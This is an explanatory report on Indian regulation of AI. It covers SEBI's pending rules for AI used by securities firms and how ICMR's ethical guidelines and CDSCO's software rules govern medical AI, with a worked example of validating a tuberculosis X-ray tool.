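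The legal columnist Dewan asked in *AI Roulette* on what basis AI could be held accountable for its advice when its workings are opaque. Regulation 16C makes the firm responsible, but the firm may not understand the model either. SEBI acknowledged that generative models are hard to explain, yet it wanted documentation showing that outcomes are "explainable, traceable and repeatable". A language model can give two different answers to the same question, so many chatbots' outcomes would not be repeatable unless the firm restricted how they generate text. SEBI's annex suggests simpler models, explanation tools and human review. The RBI's draft is more realistic because it lets a lender use a model that is not fully explainable if it adds other controls.

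Small firms would find the proposals expensive. A broker with ten employees would need technical staff, a qualified senior manager, an auditor who had not worked on the system, and five years of stored data. The lighter regime depends on how a firm uses AI, not on its size, so a small broker with a customer chatbot would have the same duties as the largest broker. In October 2026, Pandey said SEBI was considering compliance rules for brokers that vary with their scale, client exposure and reliance on technology, according to IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026). He was speaking about broker compliance in general, and it is unclear whether the AI duties would also vary.

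### Guidelines still to come

Pandey has promised the final guidelines several times. In June 2026 he said SEBI would issue detailed guidelines on responsible AI, according to ICAI's *Sebi to issue guidelines on responsible use of AI in capital markets* (2026). Outlook Money's *Sebi to Issue AI/ML Guidelines for Capital Markets* reported that in August he described tiered rules with human oversight and kill switches. Kill switches had therefore moved from the optional annex into the main framework. By 24 October SEBI was finalising the text and exploring a sandbox for AI tools, according to IANS.

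VCCircle's *SEBI weighs domestic AI model for securities trading, says Chairman Tuhin Pandey* (2026) reported that SEBI is also considering an AI model under domestic control. The aim is to make regulatory tools cheaper and safer, according to Business Standard's *Sebi studies domestic AI model to make regulatory tools cheaper, safer* (2026).

On 14 November Pandey said the guidelines would come soon and cover disclosure, firms' accountability and human oversight of critical decisions, according to Business Standard's *Sebi plans AI guardrails for capital markets, focus on investor protection* (2026). SEBI does not appear to have issued them by early December, almost eighteen months after the consultation opened.

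The guidelines' legal force will depend on how SEBI issues and words them. Under the intermediaries regulations, SEBI can penalise a firm that breaks its circulars. If it issues the guidelines as a circular, as it did with the reporting duty, and words the duties as requirements, firms will have to follow them. If it keeps to what the consultation paper called "high-level principles", a broker that skips shadow testing may face no penalty until a client loses money.

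## What do the ICMR guidelines ask of medical AI, and who enforces them?

Unlike SEBI, ICMR cannot make binding rules. Its guidelines on medical AI take effect mainly through ethics committees, which must review medical research on human participants before it begins and can refuse to approve it. A separate body, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), regulates the sale of medical software.

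### The 2023 text

ICMR released its *Ethical Guidelines for Application of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research and Healthcare* in March 2023. They were the first of their kind in India, according to Firstpost's *ICMR comes up with first ethical guidelines for application of AI* (2023). An AI unit that ICMR shares with the Department of Health Research prepared them with a group of 14 experts, chaired by Narendra Kumar Arora of the INCLEN Trust, a research organisation. Eight of the 14 were current or former ICMR officials, and one ran research at a private imaging company. None was listed as representing patients.

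ICMR wrote its guidelines for developers, researchers, clinicians, ethics committees, institutions, sponsors and funders. The guidelines cover how a tool is developed, validated and used in care. ICMR states at the front that these groups "may" follow them, but it words most of the duties inside with "must" or "should", so a developer who misses the opening statement could easily mistake the guidelines for law.

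### What the principles ask

ICMR lists ten principles: autonomy; safety and risk minimisation; trustworthiness; data privacy; accountability and liability; data quality; accessibility, equity and inclusiveness; collaboration; non-discrimination and fairness; and validity.

Under the guidelines' autonomy principle, patients must know when AI is involved in their care and may refuse it. If the doctor and the tool disagree, the patient should hear both recommendations and decide whether to accept the tool's. This respects the patient's choice, but it leaves a difficult medical judgement to the person least equipped to make it. In such cases, ICMR suggests that the doctor consult colleagues or the developer, which will probably help the patient more.

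On safety, ICMR wants developers to test a tool in the settings where people will use it, and across age groups, ethnic groups and social classes. Any tool that could cause severe injury needs a manual override. If researchers learn of a new harm, they must tell the ethics committee and the patients, who can then withdraw.

Under the privacy principle, developers should anonymise patient data unless they need it in identifiable form. An X-ray can carry a patient's name in the file's metadata and on the image itself, so developers have to remove it from both. People should also be able to remove their data from an AI system at any time. That is difficult in practice, because deleting a scan from a database does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it. ICMR does not say whether the developer would have to retrain the model.

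Under ICMR's guidelines, the designer, developer or manufacturer may be liable if the tool is flawed, and the hospital or doctor may be liable if they used it badly. Elsewhere, though, ICMR puts the duty to compensate an injured patient on "all stakeholders" without explaining how they should divide the payment. SEBI's rule is much clearer because it makes one firm solely responsible.

The fairness duties include the harshest sanction in the guidelines. After "any allegation of discrimination" or sign of bias, a tool must stop operating until its manufacturer shows a "competent authority" that the tool is free of bias. ICMR doesn't name the authority. Taken literally, one unproven complaint could shut down a screening programme that finds hundreds of tuberculosis cases, and no tool could be shown to be entirely free of bias.

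The guidelines are most useful on validation. ICMR asks for testing on data collected independently of the training set, a comparison with the best existing diagnostic method, and preferably a study of new patients as well as old records. It also recommends testing the tool again at each site before deployment, because a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another.

### How an ethics committee reviews an AI study

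The committee first decides, based on risk, whether a study is exempt, gets an expedited review or goes to the full committee. ICMR advises committees that often see AI projects to consider adding data scientists and lawyers who know technology and medical law. Other committees can invite experts when necessary.

Members then ask whether the study needs AI, what the alternatives are and whether the researchers are qualified. ICMR provides a 17-item checklist that researchers can use to describe the tool, its funding, its risks and the people accountable for it.

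The committee also checks where the data came from, how good they are, who will store and share them, and whether the hospital originally collected them for another purpose. It looks for bias by comparing the people in the training and test data with the people the tool is meant for. Poor or remote communities may need extra representation so that the tool works as well for them as for others.

The committee reviews the evidence for the tool's accuracy, the plan for testing it and the suitability of the study sites. It also asks what happens if the tool malfunctions and who will pay for injuries. If the developers plan to keep training the model during the study, the committee must consider how the changes could affect participants. This is demanding work for a committee of doctors and laypeople, but ICMR suggests only that members receive occasional training in AI.

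Researchers normally need written consent from each participant. They must explain the alternatives, including no treatment, and which parts of the procedure a person performs and which a machine performs. They should ask participants to repeat the explanation in their own words to check their understanding. ICMR also expects a process for people who refuse.

The committee may waive consent if the research involves less than minimal risk and the waiver does not endanger participants' rights or welfare. ICMR also allows a waiver for studies of old records that use anonymised data, but researchers still need the committee's approval to use those records. After approving a study, the committee reviews its progress and any adverse events, and can visit the site.

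### What the law backs

The ethics committee's role has a legal basis that the AI guidelines lack. The New Drugs and Clinical Trials Rules 2019 require committees that oversee clinical trials to register with CDSCO. Institutions that do other biomedical research must also have a committee and register it with an authority in the health ministry. Authorities can suspend or cancel the registration of a committee that breaks the rules.

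For this second kind of research, the rules refer to ICMR's general ethical guidelines of 2017. They don't mention the AI guidelines, which ICMR issued in 2023, four years after the rules. A committee can therefore reject an AI study for failing the 2017 standards on consent or risk, and use the 2023 text to work out what those standards mean for an algorithm. But skipping something that appears only in the 2023 text, such as testing at every new site, doesn't break the rules.

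### What CDSCO requires of medical software

CDSCO's powers come from the Drugs and Cosmetics Act 1940 and the Medical Devices Rules 2017, which are binding. In February 2020 the government brought medical devices, including software, within the Act's definition of a "drug", according to Conventus Law. Selling diagnostic software without the necessary licence can therefore be a crime.

For years companies had little guidance on how the rules applied to software. CDSCO released a draft guide in October 2025. Before that, India had no defined way to track changes to an algorithm after deployment, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *The Next Frontier in MedTech Regulation*. CDSCO published the final guide on 21 July 2026, according to MedTech Spectrum's *India Regulatory Reference* (2026). CDSCO's *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026) explains existing rules and adds no new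 controls.

Software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. CDSCO gives the examples of programs that analyse X-rays and AI tools that screen for cancer. Appointment systems and fitness apps that make no claims about disease fall outside the rules. For software that works without being part of a physical device, the risk class depends on the patient's condition and on what the software's output is for:

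| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Guides the next step | Only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | D (high risk) | C | B |
| Serious | C | B | A (low risk) |
| Non-serious | B | A | A |

State authorities license the manufacture of software in classes A and B, although some class A products need only registration. CDSCO licenses classes C and D and all imports. Because the class depends largely on the manufacturer's stated purpose, a company has a reason to describe its product as an aid to doctors, even if it expects hospitals without a specialist to rely on the product alone.

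An applicant must disclose who is in the training, validation and test data and where they come from, and provide evidence on bias. An applicant that trained or validated its model abroad must justify using it in India. CDSCO says companies "may" supplement foreign evidence with a study of Indian patients, which is weaker than ICMR's call for testing at each site.

After launch, companies should watch for drift, a decline in accuracy as patients or equipment change. They need approval for major changes, such as a new medical claim, and must notify the authority of minor ones. They have 15 days to report a suspected unexpected serious adverse event. Most of these are duties under the binding rules, but the advice on AI often says "should" rather than "must".

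### Example: a chest X-ray tool trained elsewhere

Suppose a district hospital wants to test a tool for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays. A foreign company trained it on X-rays from patients in Europe and claims it detects 95% of cases.

The hospital begins with 2,000 old X-rays, 200 of them from patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. It removes names from the files and images, and the ethics committee waives consent. The tool finds 160 of the 200 cases, or 80%, and wrongly flags 180 of the 1,800 people without the disease. These errors may occur because the hospital's machine is older than those in Europe, or because the tool confuses scars from past infections with active disease.

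With those results, if 50 of the next 1,000 patients had tuberculosis, the tool would miss about 10 of them. It would flag about 135 people, of whom only 40 would be ill. The committee should ask for figures like these, broken down by age, sex and background, before it lets the tool influence anyone's care.

If the company offered to retrain the tool on the hospital's scans, ICMR would expect the health ministry's screening committee to approve the international collaboration. It would also expect consent from any patients who had not already agreed to share their data.

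The second stage involves new patients, who give written consent. A radiologist reads every X-ray, with or without the tool, and anyone who refuses the tool still gets the radiologist's reading. If the tool has no Indian licence, the company needs a test licence to import it for the study. If India has never approved a similar device, CDSCO must also permit the study itself. For a tool already licensed for this use, the ethics committee's approval would probably be enough.

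The tool's class would depend on what the company claims it does. If the company claims that it aids the radiologist, it would probably fall in class B or C, depending on whether CDSCO treats tuberculosis as a serious or critical condition. It would move up one class if the company claims that it replaces the radiologist's diagnosis.

### From research to routine care

The ethics committee's oversight ends with the study. If the company gets a licence and sells the tool to a second hospital, no committee has to review how that hospital uses it. ICMR asks hospitals to test the tool locally, train staff, tell patients about it and have an alternative ready if it fails. But CDSCO's licensing duties fall on manufacturers and importers, not on doctors. The second hospital could skip the steps ICMR asks for and start using the tool immediately without breaking any rule specific to AI.

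If an AI tool missed a patient's tuberculosis, the patient could sue for negligence. A court might treat the ICMR guidelines as evidence of good practice, but would not have to.

Routine use of medical AI is already widespread in India. Since April 2023, doctors have received AI suggestions of possible diagnoses in more than 282 million consultations on the government's telemedicine service, according to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (2026). Health workers have also screened more than 160,000 people for tuberculosis with an AI tool that analyses coughs.

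The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's strategy, published in February 2026, describes the current arrangements as partially fragmented. The ministry recommends sorting tools by risk, monitoring them after deployment and making it possible to tell who is liable for harm. It also wants compliance with safety standards to determine whether a tool may enter or stay in the health system. That would close much of the gap after research ends, but the strategy is non-binding guidance. Health is also a matter for India's states, so the ministry would need their cooperation.

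The ministry launched BODH, a testing platform, alongside the strategy. It lets developers evaluate models on varied health data without receiving the data, according to News On AIR's *Health Minister Unveils National AI-in-Healthcare Strategy and Data Platform* (2026). This could make it easier to check whether a foreign tool works on Indian patients, although a hospital would still need to test the tool on its own equipment. *AI in MedTech* (2026), an industry paper that the health minister released in August, calls for predictable regulation of AI that changes over its lifetime.

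### Compliance and criticism

ICMR does not ask committees or developers to report how closely they follow the guidelines, so compliance is hard to judge. It asks developers to publish their audits but sets no penalty for those who don't.

The technology forum Hasgeek chose the guidelines for its *Policy Reviews* (2023), a project on the gap between what policies intend and how people implement them. In September 2026, the World Health Organization called for stronger ethics oversight of AI health research. It warned that existing oversight may not fully address risks involving data, bias and accountability, according to Business Standard's *WHO calls for stronger ethics oversight of AI-related health research* (2026). The WHO was describing a worldwide problem, which plausibly exists in India too because the Indian guidelines demand little expertise from committees.

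### Chatbots and generative AI

ICMR calls the guidelines a living document, but its website still offers the 2023 version. Parts of that version are out of date. For example, it predates the data protection act and tells researchers to follow two draft data laws that Parliament never passed.

The guidelines also fit generative AI poorly. ICMR suggests that chatbots could help people who are not ready to see a mental health professional, but it does not discuss models that generate text or their tendency to produce false information. ICMR also insists that people always supervise health AI appropriately, which is hard to reconcile with a chatbot that someone consults alone.

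Some of the principles apply well to chatbots, such as telling users that they are dealing with a machine and having a doctor check advice that affects treatment. The validation methods are harder to apply. A hospital can count how many tuberculosis cases an X-ray tool misses, but a chatbot's answer about chest pain may be accurate, incomplete and badly worded at the same time. An ethics committee also cannot easily check whether the training data represent Indian patients if the model learned from a large part of the internet.

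CDSCO's guidance is more up to date, as CDSCO defines hallucination and expects manufacturers to monitor for it. But its rules apply only to products the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose. A company that sells a general chatbot and tells users not to rely on it for medical advice would probably not need a licence, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. Those conversations are not research either, so no ethics committee reviews them.
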